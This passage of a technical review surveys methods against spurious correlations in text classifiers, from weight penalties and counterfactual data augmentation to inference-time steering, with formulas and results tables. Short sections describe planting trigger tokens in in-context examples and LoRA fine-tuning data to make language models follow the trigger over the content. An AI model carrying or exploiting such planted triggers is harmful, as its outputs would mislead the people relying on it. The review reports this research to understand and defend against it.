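Accuracy on the majority group fell because some of the classifier's correct answers had depended on the spurious words, so the earlier score had overstated how well it recognised praise.

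Whether deletion helps overall depends on the mix of groups. Suppose accuracy falls by *l* points on the majority group and rises by *g* points on the minority group, and the majority group makes up a share *m* of the sentences. The overall change is

(1 − m)g − ml

If *g* and *l* are both 20, deletion leaves the combined score unchanged when the groups are equally large and lowers it by 16 points when the majority group makes up 90% of the data. If *g* is 30 and *l* is still 20, the score is unchanged when the majority group makes up 60%. AUC is not exactly a weighted average across groups, but Wang and Culotta's combined score did fall because their majority group was larger. A developer who looked only at that score would restore the deleted words. Deletion is worthwhile if the correlation is likely to weaken after deployment, or if errors in the minority group do more harm, as when a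 website removes harmless comments about gay people.

On film reviews, deleting words in the order given by the word classifier worked much better than deleting them at random. Wang and Culotta also tried keeping only the words in a published sentiment lexicon, but this scored 0.05 to 0.2 lower than their own method. The lexicon lacked words such as "typo", which is a complaint in a Kindle review. Their automatic ranking also made mistakes, such as placing "parasites", which annotators had marked as causal, among the five words most likely to be spurious in Wikipedia comments. The classifier cannot recover from such a mistake once the word is deleted.

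### Penalising words by type

Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, made the intervention adjustable. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures the classifier's errors on the training texts. A common addition, L2 regularisation, adds the squares of all the weights to the loss, so that a word keeps a large weight only if it reduces the errors enough to justify it. Wang and colleagues divided the vocabulary into causal words *C*, spurious words *S* and remaining words *R*, and gave each set its own penalty:

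Loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + (λ_c/|C|) Σ_C w² + (λ_s/|S|) Σ_S w² + (λ_r/|R|) Σ_R w²

Here *J* is the error on one text, *w* is a word's weight, and |*C*| is the number of causal words. The three *λ* values set the strength of the penalties. Raising *λ_s* pushes the weights of spurious words towards zero, which in the limit is equivalent to deleting those words. In the paper's example, the weight of "Spielberg" falls from 0.874 to 0.290, while that of "interesting" rises from 0.576 to 0.712.

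Wang and colleagues tested the method on counterfactual examples, which are reviews edited to reverse their sentiment. The edits mostly replace causal words, so a classifier that relies on the other words will keep its original prediction. The film reviews came from Kaushik and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues edited 500 Kindle reviews themselves. Two students labelled the heavily weighted words (the short list below) and then the whole vocabulary (the full list), which raised the number of causal words for film reviews from 65 to 362. The table gives accuracy in per cent for bag-of-words logistic regression.

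| Training method | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, edited | Kindle, original | Kindle, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same penalty for all words | 84.5 | 56.7 | 85.3 | 41.2 |
| Spurious words deleted | 83.5 | 63.3 | 85.0 | 51.0 |
| Penalty on spurious words, short list | 83.6 | 63.2 | 85.7 | 54.5 |
| Penalty on all non-causal words, short list | 82.1 | 65.8 | 84.3 | 55.7 |
| Penalty on all non-causal words, full list | 84.3 | 70.0 | 85.5 | 64.1 |

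Penalising spurious words instead of deleting them made no difference on film reviews but gained 3.5 points on Kindle reviews. Most of the improvement came from combining the longer list of causal words with a penalty on all other words. The number of causal words a method can identify therefore seems to matter more than how it suppresses the known spurious words. Consistent with this, penalising causal words changed accuracy on edited reviews more than penalising spurious words did.

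Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. The combined score in the deletion experiment did change, but it was measured on sentences chosen because they contained strongly weighted words. Even the best penalties left a 14-point gap between original and edited film reviews. Adding edited reviews to the training data narrowed the gap much further. Accuracy was then 86.9% on edited film reviews and 72.0% on edited Kindle reviews, but it fell to 75.2% on the original Kindle reviews.

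Wang and colleagues also tested fairness, using a table of about 65,000 applications to US law schools instead of text. They treated entrance-test scores and grades as causal and gender as spurious. Among applicants who were actually admitted, the rate at which an ordinary classifier predicted admission differed by 10.2 percentage points between men and women. A strong penalty on gender cut the gap to 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. This would be harder with text, where gender is not confined to a single column and can show in names, pronouns and many other words.

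### Selecting features inside a transformer

BERT has no single weight for each word, so neither method applies to it directly. Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, applied selection to the inputs of the network's last layer. They drew on earlier findings that ordinary fine-tuning produces good internal representations of both causal and spurious features. If so, much of the problem lies in how the last layer weights those features.

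The Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier (CCR) has two stages. The first fine-tunes BERT to condense each text into 128 or 150 numbers, the features. An extra term in the loss reduces the correlations between these features, so each is less likely to mix causal and spurious information. The second stage freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer with two changes to the loss.

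One change rewards features that make a difference. For every text, the program sets each feature to zero in turn and recalculates the probability of the correct label. If *p* is the probability with all features in place and *p_j* the probability without feature *j*, then the probability that the feature is both necessary and sufficient is at least

max(0, p − p_j)

If removing a feature lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the bound is 0.3. The loss rewards high values of this bound. (The paper prints 1 − *p_j* in place of *p_j*, which would reward features whose removal changes nothing.)

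These probabilities come from the classifier itself, so a spurious feature can also score well on texts where it points to the correct label. The other change, inverse propensity weighting, works against this by weighting each text in inverse proportion to how common its group is. Zhou and Zhu have no group labels, so they use the first-stage model's mistakes as a stand-in for the minority group. If that model classified 900 of 1,000 toxic comments correctly, each of the 900 gets a weight of 1/0.9 and each of the other 100 gets a weight of 1/0.1. Both groups then have a total weight of 1,000.

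CCR was compared with two earlier methods that also give extra weight to a first model's mistakes. JTT trains a whole second model, while AFR retrains only the last layer. CCR was also compared with two methods that use group labels, deep feature reweighting and group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group. In the MNLI sentence pairs, the suspect feature was negation, since 76% of the 14,671 training pairs with a negation word were contradictions.

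| Method | Group labels | CivilComments, overall | CivilComments, worst group | MNLI, overall | MNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 92.6% | 57.4% | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| JTT | No | 91.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| AFR | No | 89.8% | 68.7% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CCR | No | 90.0% | 70.7% | 80.7% | 75.2% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.9% | 69.9% | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Yes | 87.2% | 70.1% | 82.1% | 74.7% |

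CCR raised the worst group's score by 13 points on CivilComments and 7 on MNLI, while the overall score fell by about 2 points. Its lead over JTT and AFR is less certain, because Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment once and took the other methods' results on these two datasets from an earlier paper. Ravuru and Srivastava also build balanced groups without human annotation, but their results are not directly comparable with Zhou and Zhu's because they take the worst of 16 groups on CivilComments, where Zhou and Zhu list only four.

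Zhou and Zhu tested each part of CCR separately on restaurant and business reviews that a program had rewritten, putting low-rated reviews in Hemingway's style and high-rated ones in Shakespeare's. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 85.0% accuracy on the worst group. Feature selection alone raised this to 85.8%, weighting alone to 85.7%, and decorrelation alone to 86.6%. All three together reached 88.7%, so most of the benefit of causal selection depends on the other two parts. Replacing CCR's weights with AFR's gave 89.2%, but that difference is too small to be meaningful from a single run.

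### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

Joshi and colleagues distinguished an irrelevant name from a word such as "not", which is necessary but not sufficient for determining the label. This distinction leads to an objection to all attempts to remove spurious features. In one of their examples, "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Nobody can determine the label without knowing whether "not" is there, so erasing the word destroys information that the task requires.

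They tested the difference with RoBERTa on MNLI. The irrelevant feature was two exclamation marks, which they added to the end of the second sentence in a quarter of the pairs so that 90% of those pairs had the label "neutral". The necessary feature was word overlap between the two sentences. Replacing a shared word usually changes the label. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The teacher paid the doctor".

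One experiment balanced the data so that neither exclamation marks nor word overlap predicted the label, then erased each feature from the model's internal representation. The erasure method repeatedly trains a simple classifier to detect the feature and removes the direction in the representation that this classifier uses. Erasing the exclamation marks had little effect on accuracy. Erasing word overlap took around 300 rounds, and accuracy on the minority group dropped sharply when the feature disappeared.

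Balancing the data without erasing anything also worked differently for the two features. A model trained only on pairs with exclamation marks did about as well on pairs without them. But a model trained on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. Joshi and colleagues suggest that high-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. The label of a high-overlap pair may depend on a synonym, while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place.

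They then measured how easily a simple classifier could still detect each feature after training on balanced data, with higher scores meaning easier detection. The score for the exclamation marks fell from 47.6 to 10.2, while the score for word overlap stayed almost the same, going from 3.5 to 3.6. Detecting a feature inside a model is poor evidence that the model misuses it, because a model that has learned what "not good" means must retain the information that "not" was there.

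The objection implies that a list of words to delete should include names but not negations. "Not" meets the definition of a causal word, but an automatic ranking may still select it for deletion because its effects in different contexts partly cancel out. Deleting it would do limited damage to a bag-of-words classifier, which can only add the same weight for "not" whatever word comes next. The deletion could harm a transformer more, because a transformer can represent the combination of "not" and the next word.

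Penalizing causal and spurious words separately does not solve the problem. If "not" counts as causal, the classifier can give it a large negative weight and misclassify "not bad at all". If it counts as spurious, its weight shrinks and the classifier fails to recognize "not good" as negative. Neither choice captures how "not" changes the meaning of nearby words, though adding pairs such as "not good" to the vocabulary would help.

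CCR is less exposed to this problem because it erases nothing and one of its internal features may represent "not good" as a unit. Joshi and colleagues argue that balancing helps with necessary features because it gives rare combinations, such as a negation in a pair that is not a contradiction, more weight in training. CCR's gain on MNLI is consistent with this explanation. But CCR retrains only the last layer, so it cannot use a combination that the frozen layers never learned to represent.

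### Shortcuts from examples in a prompt

Joshi and colleagues saw large language models as a promising solution. These models have learned many grammatical constructions, and a few examples in a prompt can replace a large, biased training set. However, they have no task-specific vocabulary for a developer to prune, and the examples in the prompt can contain a spurious correlation of their own.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted such correlations. They gave a model four labelled examples and added a trigger to those with one of the labels. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut". Then they added the same trigger, which a person would ignore, to test texts with a different label.

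The largest model tested, OPT-13B, classified 96.0% of film-review sentences correctly under normal conditions. The trigger word lowered this by 20.6 points and the trigger sentence by 33.7. GPT2-large fell from 63.3% to about 12% with the word, which is far below chance, so it must have been following the trigger. When the trigger was only in the prompt or only in the test text, accuracy nearly always changed by a few points at most. The large drops therefore came from the association between trigger and label, not from the odd wording.

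Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more susceptible. The largest of the four OPT models had the biggest drop in six of eight comparisons, but the trend among the smaller sizes was irregular. Marking just one of eight examples caused a large drop, and Shakespearean or biblical style also worked as a trigger. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists other cues that models pick up from examples, including the position of a piece of text and the overlap between two passages. GPT-2 and OPT are now very old, so these numbers are weak evidence about current models.

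### Shortcuts from fine-tuning

Developers also fine-tune large language models as classifiers, often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) inserted a token (a word or word fragment) that correlated with one label into the training texts. In the paper's most extreme case, the token was part of a date and the researchers modified every training sample. A normally trained model put 14,003 of 25,000 texts in one class and 10,997 in the other. A model trained with a token tied to the first class put 24,686 in that class, and one trained with a token tied to the second put 24,488 there.

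The companion paper *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, which tested three model families on four datasets, notes that accidental artefacts in the data can have the same effect as a token inserted by an attacker. Changing the number of trainable parameters does not reliably reduce a model's reliance on such a token. In a thesis on the same problem, Mateos Salles found that giving LoRA more trainable parameters increased this reliance when there were few insertions but reduced it when there were many.

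A shortcut can also consist of grammar alone. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sequences of parts of speech that occur mainly with one subject area. They fine-tuned three sizes of the OLMo-2 language model on 21,606 simple facts and gave each type of fact its own sequence. For example, every sentence linking a place to its country used the same sequence of verbs, adverbs and nouns. The wording was neutral, so only the sequence revealed the type of fact.

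The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts correctly when they appeared in the sentence structure used for them in training, but only 40% when they appeared in a structure from another subject area. The smaller models fell from 93% to 42% and from 92% to 51%. Replacing key words with their antonyms while keeping the usual structure made little difference, and the largest model still gave the expected answer 93% of the time. Since the researchers controlled the training data, these results are good evidence that fine-tuning can make a model's knowledge depend on sentence structure.

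Their evidence on existing classifiers is weaker. They tested models on sentiment in tweets and on sentence pairs, using prompt templates from a public training collection. When they reworded the prompts with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on tweets with templates they considered familiar and 48% with the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% with both.

Shaib and colleagues counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not. A close rewording of a prompt that failed is likely to fail again, so some of the gap would appear even without a link between structure and subject. Many of the scores are multiples of a sixth, an eighth or a ninth, which suggests very few test cases. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative, because nobody outside the companies knows whether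 those models were trained on the collection.

The newest evidence comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who removed every noun from sentence pairs and asked eight large language models to classify what was left. They measured the share of above-chance performance that survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy after removal − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

With three labels, chance accuracy is 33.3%. A fine-tuned RoBERTa classified 87.8% of MNLI pairs correctly with the nouns and about 72.5% without them, which gives an *R* of 72. The seven language models that answer directly had *R* values of 36 to 70 on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 on ANLI, whose annotators wrote the second sentences to fool strong models. In one model family, a version more than four times larger had no higher an *R* on MNLI.

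A model might have seen the MNLI pairs before and recognised them from fragments. To rule this out, the researchers created 368 new pairs, most of them based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some followed MNLI's writing instructions, and others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. When function words such as "not" were removed instead, the advantage reversed. The models were therefore using these cues rather than their memory of the benchmark.

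This shows what models do when little else is left in the text, but it doesn't prove that they depend on the same cues in intact sentences. Negation is also a necessary feature, so using it is not a fault in itself. The one exception was Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers and kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. It answered only 400 items per task, too few to conclude that reasoning removes the problem.

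Erasing features that can mislead a language model is the wrong aim if the model needs some of them. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a method, GRASP, that modifies parameter updates to prevent new reliance on a feature while leaving the model's existing knowledge of it intact. In a test on a coding model, where fine-tuning on insecure code had caused harmful answers to unrelated questions, GRASP removed all the harmful answers and kept 98% of the gain on the coding task. That is a different problem from text classification, but the same principle would answer much of Joshi and colleagues' objection.

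### Correcting answers while the model runs

Some users cannot retrain a model or do not know which feature misleads it. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner studied this situation in hospital records in *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases, and changed one word that gave the patient's gender. The medical evidence stayed the same, but the model's answer changed in 25.1% of cases. The rate ranged from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension.

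One existing remedy is activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers as it processes a text. CAA averages the difference in these numbers between paired contrasting prompts and adds the result at one layer. FairSteer makes a similar change only when a trained detector finds signs of bias. Both methods need example pairs built around a known feature.

Sakib and colleagues' own method, Trajectory-Guided Steering (TGS), does not alter the internal numbers. It reads them to decide whether to adjust the final scores for "yes" and "no". At each layer, the program calculates a margin, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", as if the model had to answer at that point. It then compares the margin at an early layer, *m_e*, with the margin at the last layer, *m_l*:

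- If the two margins favour different answers, the program changes nothing.
- If they agree and the preference has grown by more than a threshold, it reinforces the early preference by setting a correction *e* = *m_e*.
- If they agree but the preference has not grown enough, it opposes an early "yes" by setting *e* = −*m_e* and leaves an early "no" alone.

The margin of the final answer then changes from *m* to *m* + 2*αe*, where *α* is the strength of the correction. Reinforcement can fix errors because the model sometimes generates a different answer from the one its layers favoured. On these records, the program reinforced 47% of the answers, opposed 13% and left 40% unchanged.

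The researchers counted how many wrong answers each method corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong. CAA and FairSteer used 30% of the documents for training, so their results cover the other 70%.

| Method | Documents tested | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken | Net gain in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 70% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3 |
| FairSteer | 70% | 11.0% | 1.5% | 19 |
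| TGS | 70% | 17.7% | 1.2% | 146 |
| Instruction to use clinical findings only | All | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | All | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |
| TGS | All | 17.7% | 1.3% | 201 |

The net gain of 201 is only about 1.2% of the roughly 17,200 answers. Step-by-step reasoning may have done poorly partly because the researchers counted replies with no usable answer as wrong.

TGS has no information about gender, but its corrections were concentrated on gender-related mistakes. It fixed 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender word changed and 4.9% of those that remained. To check whether the first kind was easier to fix, the researchers pushed every wrong answer equally hard towards the correct one. This fixed the two kinds at nearly the same rate, 13.7% and 14.8%.

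The method also produced net gains with two other models of similar size, but Sakib and colleagues did not test larger ones. Overall, the share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%, but it rose slightly for two of the 16 diseases and was still 38.0% for hypertension.

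## Training on counterfactual examples

Instead of adjusting a classifier's weights, developers can change the texts it learns from. They turn some of the texts into counterfactual examples and train on the originals and the edited versions together. Researchers call the combined set counterfactually augmented data. Nobody has to list the spurious words in advance, as this pair shows:

- Negative: "The new Spielberg film is dreadful."
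- Positive: "The new Spielberg film is wonderful."

"Spielberg" appears once with each label, so within the pair it gives no information about the label. The same goes for "new" and "film". Suppose a bag-of-words logistic regression gives "wonderful" a weight of 2 and "dreadful" a weight of −2, and let *s* be the weight of "Spielberg". The training loss on the pair is

ln(1 + e^(−(2 + s))) + ln(1 + e^(−(2 − s)))

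The total loss is lowest at *s* = 0, where it is 0.25. At *s* = 1.2, the loss on the positive sentence is smaller, but the loss on the negative one grows by more, and the total rises to 0.41. Training therefore pushes the weight of "Spielberg" towards zero.

The correlation cancels completely only if every text containing the spurious word gets an edited partner. If a share *p* of the texts that mention Spielberg are positive, and editors revise a random fraction *q* of them, the positive share becomes

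(p + q(1 − p)) / (1 + q)

Starting from 90%, editing every text brings the share down to 50%, but editing one in ten brings it down only to 83%.

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) describes the same effect in causal terms. The editor sets the label and holds everything else constant, which breaks the link between the label and features that merely accompany it.

### Reviews edited by people

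In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues trained text classifiers on film reviews that crowd workers had revised. Two workers revised each of the 2,440 reviews. The researchers inspected every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one per review at random. Many workers just replaced adjectives. Others put praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, or changed "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic".

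The table gives accuracy in per cent for a linear classifier, with one weight per word, and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
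| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

When trained on the set in which half the reviews were edited, instead of on 3,400 original reviews, the linear classifier scored 1.4 points lower on original reviews and 33 points higher on edited ones. BERT scored 1.7 points lower on original reviews and 9 points higher on edited ones. The linear classifier improved less when edited reviews made up only a small part of the training data, as expected from the formula above.

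Training on edited reviews alone doesn't work, because editing reverses the spurious correlations instead of removing them. If "horror" appeared mostly in negative reviews before, it appears mostly in positive ones afterwards. Kaushik and colleagues also deleted the edited passages from the original reviews and trained on the remaining text, which should fit either label. The linear classifier still labelled 57.8% of the original test reviews correctly, so the rest of a review contains spurious clues.

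The same pool of workers edited the training reviews and the test reviews, so a classifier could have learned the workers' editing habits. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Tests on text from other sources are therefore better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of classifier on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Classifiers trained on the half-edited set did better than those trained on the same number of original reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons, and BERT gained 3.6 to 5.1 points.

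Each revised review took a worker about five minutes and cost 65 cents. The whole study, which also covered sentence pairs, cost $10,778.

### Replacing causal words with antonyms

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, replaced the human editors with a program:

1. It trains a logistic regression on the original texts and takes the words with the largest weights as candidates.
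2. It removes a candidate from each text that contains it. Among texts with the opposite label, it then looks for the most similar context around some other candidate.
3. If the candidate's best match in the whole dataset has a similarity above 0.95, the program treats the word as causal.
4. It looks up antonyms and accepts only those whose weight has the opposite sign.
5. It replaces every causal word in a training text with an antonym, reverses the label, and retrains the classifier on the old and new texts together.

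For example, "This is one of the funniest movies I have seen" matches a negative sentence with "worst" in the same place. The similarity is 0.980, so "funniest" counts as causal. Annotators accepted 27 of the 32 words the program identified as causal in film reviews and 19 of the 23 in Kindle reviews. But the program missed most causal words. Annotators who went through the whole vocabulary listed 282 for full film reviews and 264 for Kindle reviews.

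The next table shows accuracy in per cent for logistic regression. People wrote all the edited test texts.

| Added to the original training texts | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, edited | Film sentences, original | Film sentences, edited | Kindle, original | Kindle, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6 | 61.5 | 71.1 | 60.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| Antonym swaps, words found by program | 74.2 | 74.4 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 86.6 | 62.4 |
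| Antonym swaps, words listed by people | 77.3 | 85.7 | 68.5 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 72.0 |
| Human edits | 81.8 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 76.2 | – | – |

Without augmentation, accuracy was 10 to 37 points lower on edited texts than on originals. Wang and Culotta report recovering 12 to 25 points, but those gains required people to list the causal words or edit the reviews. The fully automatic version gained 5.5 to 13 points. Listing words takes little effort, though, and accuracy levelled off after about 100 of them.

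Training on automatically generated counterfactuals also lowered the score on original film reviews by 7.4 points. Wang and Culotta attribute such losses to the weakening of spurious correlations that still help on original test data. But human edits should weaken the same correlations, and training on them did not lower the score on these reviews, so part of the loss probably comes from generated texts with the wrong label.

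The program reverses the label of every text it alters, even if the swap doesn't reverse the meaning. In the examples below, it identifies only one word in each text as causal. The first text is from a review in Kaushik and colleagues' data, and the other two are invented.

| Original | After the swap | Label assigned | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "worst ever scenes", "3 stars out of 10" | "best ever scenes", "3 stars out of 10" | Positive | Unclear |
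| "My friend found it boring, but I loved it" | "My friend found it interesting, but I loved it" | Negative | Positive |
| "I loved this short story" | "I loved this long story" | Negative | Positive |

The last mistake is especially harmful because it trains the classifier to associate "long" with disapproval. The human editor of the first review changed both the rating and the adjective.

Even correct swaps only partly cancel a spurious correlation. In the Kindle reviews, the weight of the spurious negative word "free" moved only from −1.41 to −0.92, because the program creates a counterfactual only for reviews in which it identifies a causal word. The weight of "terrible" went from −1.28 to −2.34. This makes the classifier better at classifying edited reviews, but replacing "terrible" with a synonym the classifier hasn't learned would now remove more of the evidence than before.

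### Contrasting masked versions of a text

*C2L* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) avoids the labelling problem by masking words instead of replacing them. Masking "boring" in "The movie was boring" leaves a sentence with no clear label, so nobody has to assign one.

To find a causal word, their program first ranks words by how strongly a small change in a word's internal representation would affect the classifier's loss. This ranking can put a spurious word first, as it did with "celebrity" in "celebrity cameos do not automatically equal laughs", so the program tests the words in ranked order. A BERT model without fine-tuning suggests four replacements for the word, and the classifier labels the four resulting sentences. If it labels two positive and two negative, the program accepts the word as causal. Otherwise, the program tests the next word. In this sentence, it selected "not". Using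 four replacements makes the decision less dependent on any single prediction, but all four predictions come from a classifier that may rely on spurious words.

The program then makes two copies of each text *x*. In *x⁺* it masks a non-causal word ("The ___ was boring"), and in *x⁻* it masks the causal word ("The movie was ___"). Training adds a penalty to the usual loss:

max(0, 1 + d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻))

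Here *d* is the distance between BERT's representations of two texts. If *x* is 0.4 from *x⁺* and 0.9 from *x⁻*, the penalty is 0.5. The penalty is zero once *x⁻* is at least 1 further away than *x⁺*. Training thus moves the text's representation towards the version that kept its causal word and away from the version that lost it.

Choi and colleagues trained BERT with C2L on 1,700 original film reviews and measured 92.6% accuracy on edited reviews, against 89.3% for ordinary BERT. On edited sentence pairs, the gain from 52.7% to 54.5% was smaller than the variation between runs. The film-review result also needs some caution. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT had scored only 82.2% with the same amount of training data, so differences in fine-tuning can evidently affect accuracy more than C2L does. C2L's gains were more consistent when the training and test data came from different sources. It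 beat ordinary BERT in all eight of these tests, by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points.

C2L can fail when a text contains several causal words. Masking "excellent" in "excellent and marvelous" leaves the sentence positive, but training still pushes the original and masked versions apart. *SALAD* (2025) keeps the contrastive training but pushes the original away from a version that a large language model rewrites to have the opposite label. The contrast is clearer when the rewrite succeeds, but this method brings back the risk of wrong labels.

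### Causal words that the edits leave alone

Sentence pairs were also a problem for human edits. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 64.6% on pairs with an edited first sentence when trained on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, compared with 44.6% when trained on the same number of unedited pairs. The gain was large, but only on texts edited in the same way as the training data.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the same 8,300 pairs and tested it on MNLI, which has no edited examples. Over 20 training runs per training set, the edited data gave better results than the 1,700 original pairs alone, but no better than 8,300 unedited pairs. On a test that adds the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence, training on the edited data gave the worst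 results of the three.

One likely reason is that the edited set was more repetitive, because an edited sentence keeps most of its original wording. The edited set contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set. Huang and colleagues concluded that if an edit takes as long as writing a new example, there is no obvious reason to collect edits for training.

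Joshi and He (2021) point out in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that the cancellation that stops a classifier from using "Spielberg" can also stop it from using causal words. In their example, the first sentence describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second sentence, "The two children near the lady are eating something", follows from the first. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", which makes it a contradiction. Every other word in the second sentence, including "two", now appears once with each label, so a classifier trained on this edit learns to ignore the number. But changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction, and a classifier trained on ordinary data might have learned to use the number.

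They made the argument precise with a linear model. Each feature equals the label (+1 or −1) multiplied by a fixed strength, plus random noise. On new data, only the causal features still follow this rule. An edit moves causal features to values typical of the opposite label. If the edits move all the causal features, the trained model gives the spurious ones zero weight, as intended. If they move only some, the model also gives zero weight to the causal features they leave unchanged, because these look just like spurious features in the training data.

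Suppose the squared strengths add up to 1 for the causal features and 1 for the spurious ones, and the noise has variance 1. Let *a* be the part of the causal total that the edits cover. The ideal model uses every causal feature and no spurious one. On new data, the mean squared difference from the ideal model's output is 1/6 for a model trained without edits. For a model trained with partial edits, it is

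(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

Partial editing is therefore worse than no editing when *a* is below one half. (Joshi and He give a threshold of 0.767, but the assumptions they state lead to one half.)

Real classifiers showed the same pattern. Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' SNLI edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type. They compared this model with one fine-tuned on 1,400 unedited pairs. The columns below show percentage accuracy on different types of edit.

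| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Numbers changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one type of edit helped with that type and hurt with all the others shown, except that training on edits that replaced whole phrases also helped slightly with edits that replaced or inserted words.

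Human edits also strengthened an existing shortcut, the association between negation and contradiction. Inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, so an even larger share of the pairs with a negation were contradictions in the edited data. Joshi and He tested models on MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited pairs and 55.7% after training on edited data.

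Better pretraining reduced the benefit further. On MNLI as a whole, BERT scored about the same with edited data (60.2%) as with unedited data (59.7%), but RoBERTa scored lower with edited data (70.0%) than with unedited data (73.8%).

Training on counterfactual examples may have worked better for film reviews because the opinion in a long review appears in many places. An editor has to change several of these places and so covers more causal words. In a short sentence, changing one word is often enough to change the label.

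### More varied edits

When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 pairs but included more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose. They suggested using language models to produce more varied edits and people to label them.

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) dropped the requirement that edits be minimal and let a language model rewrite more of a review, as long as the result still resembled the original. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new sources, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits. The drawback is that as more of the text changes, fewer spurious words appear in both versions and cancel out.

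*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) starts from the spurious features instead. Its program finds the two-word phrases most strongly tied to a label, then has a language model write new sentence pairs that contain one of these phrases but have a different label. The new pairs target the kind of shortcut that human editors had made worse. The program has to identify the spurious phrases first, so the method loses one advantage of counterfactual examples.

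All these methods depend on the language model's edits changing the text's correct label. In *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 90 people checked edits by five models of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They judged that only 42% to 73% of the film-review edits had reversed the sentiment, depending on the model and the prompting method. One failed edit was meant to turn a sports report into business news. The model inserted "stock market" but left in the baseball pitcher, the teams and the score.

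Automatic checking did not solve this, because even the best judge models differed from people by an average of 23 percentage points in the share of edits they accepted. The researchers therefore concluded that people still need to be involved.

They also fine-tuned BERT on 500 original texts plus their edited versions, for each of 35 combinations of editing model and judge. Accuracy on original film-review sentences rose from 77.9% to between 78.0% and 87.5%, though some of the gain may come from doubling the training data. On edited news articles labeled by people, accuracy fell in all 35 cases, from 30.7% to between 23.5% and 30.1%.

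*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) gives the language model several attempts at each edit. If an edit fails to change a BERT classifier's answer, the program returns feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that most influenced its answer, and prompts the model to try again. The program stops once the answer changes. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent after training on edits by OLMo2-7B, a small open model. CGG is an earlier method that makes a single attempt. For sentence pairs, the model edited the second sentence.

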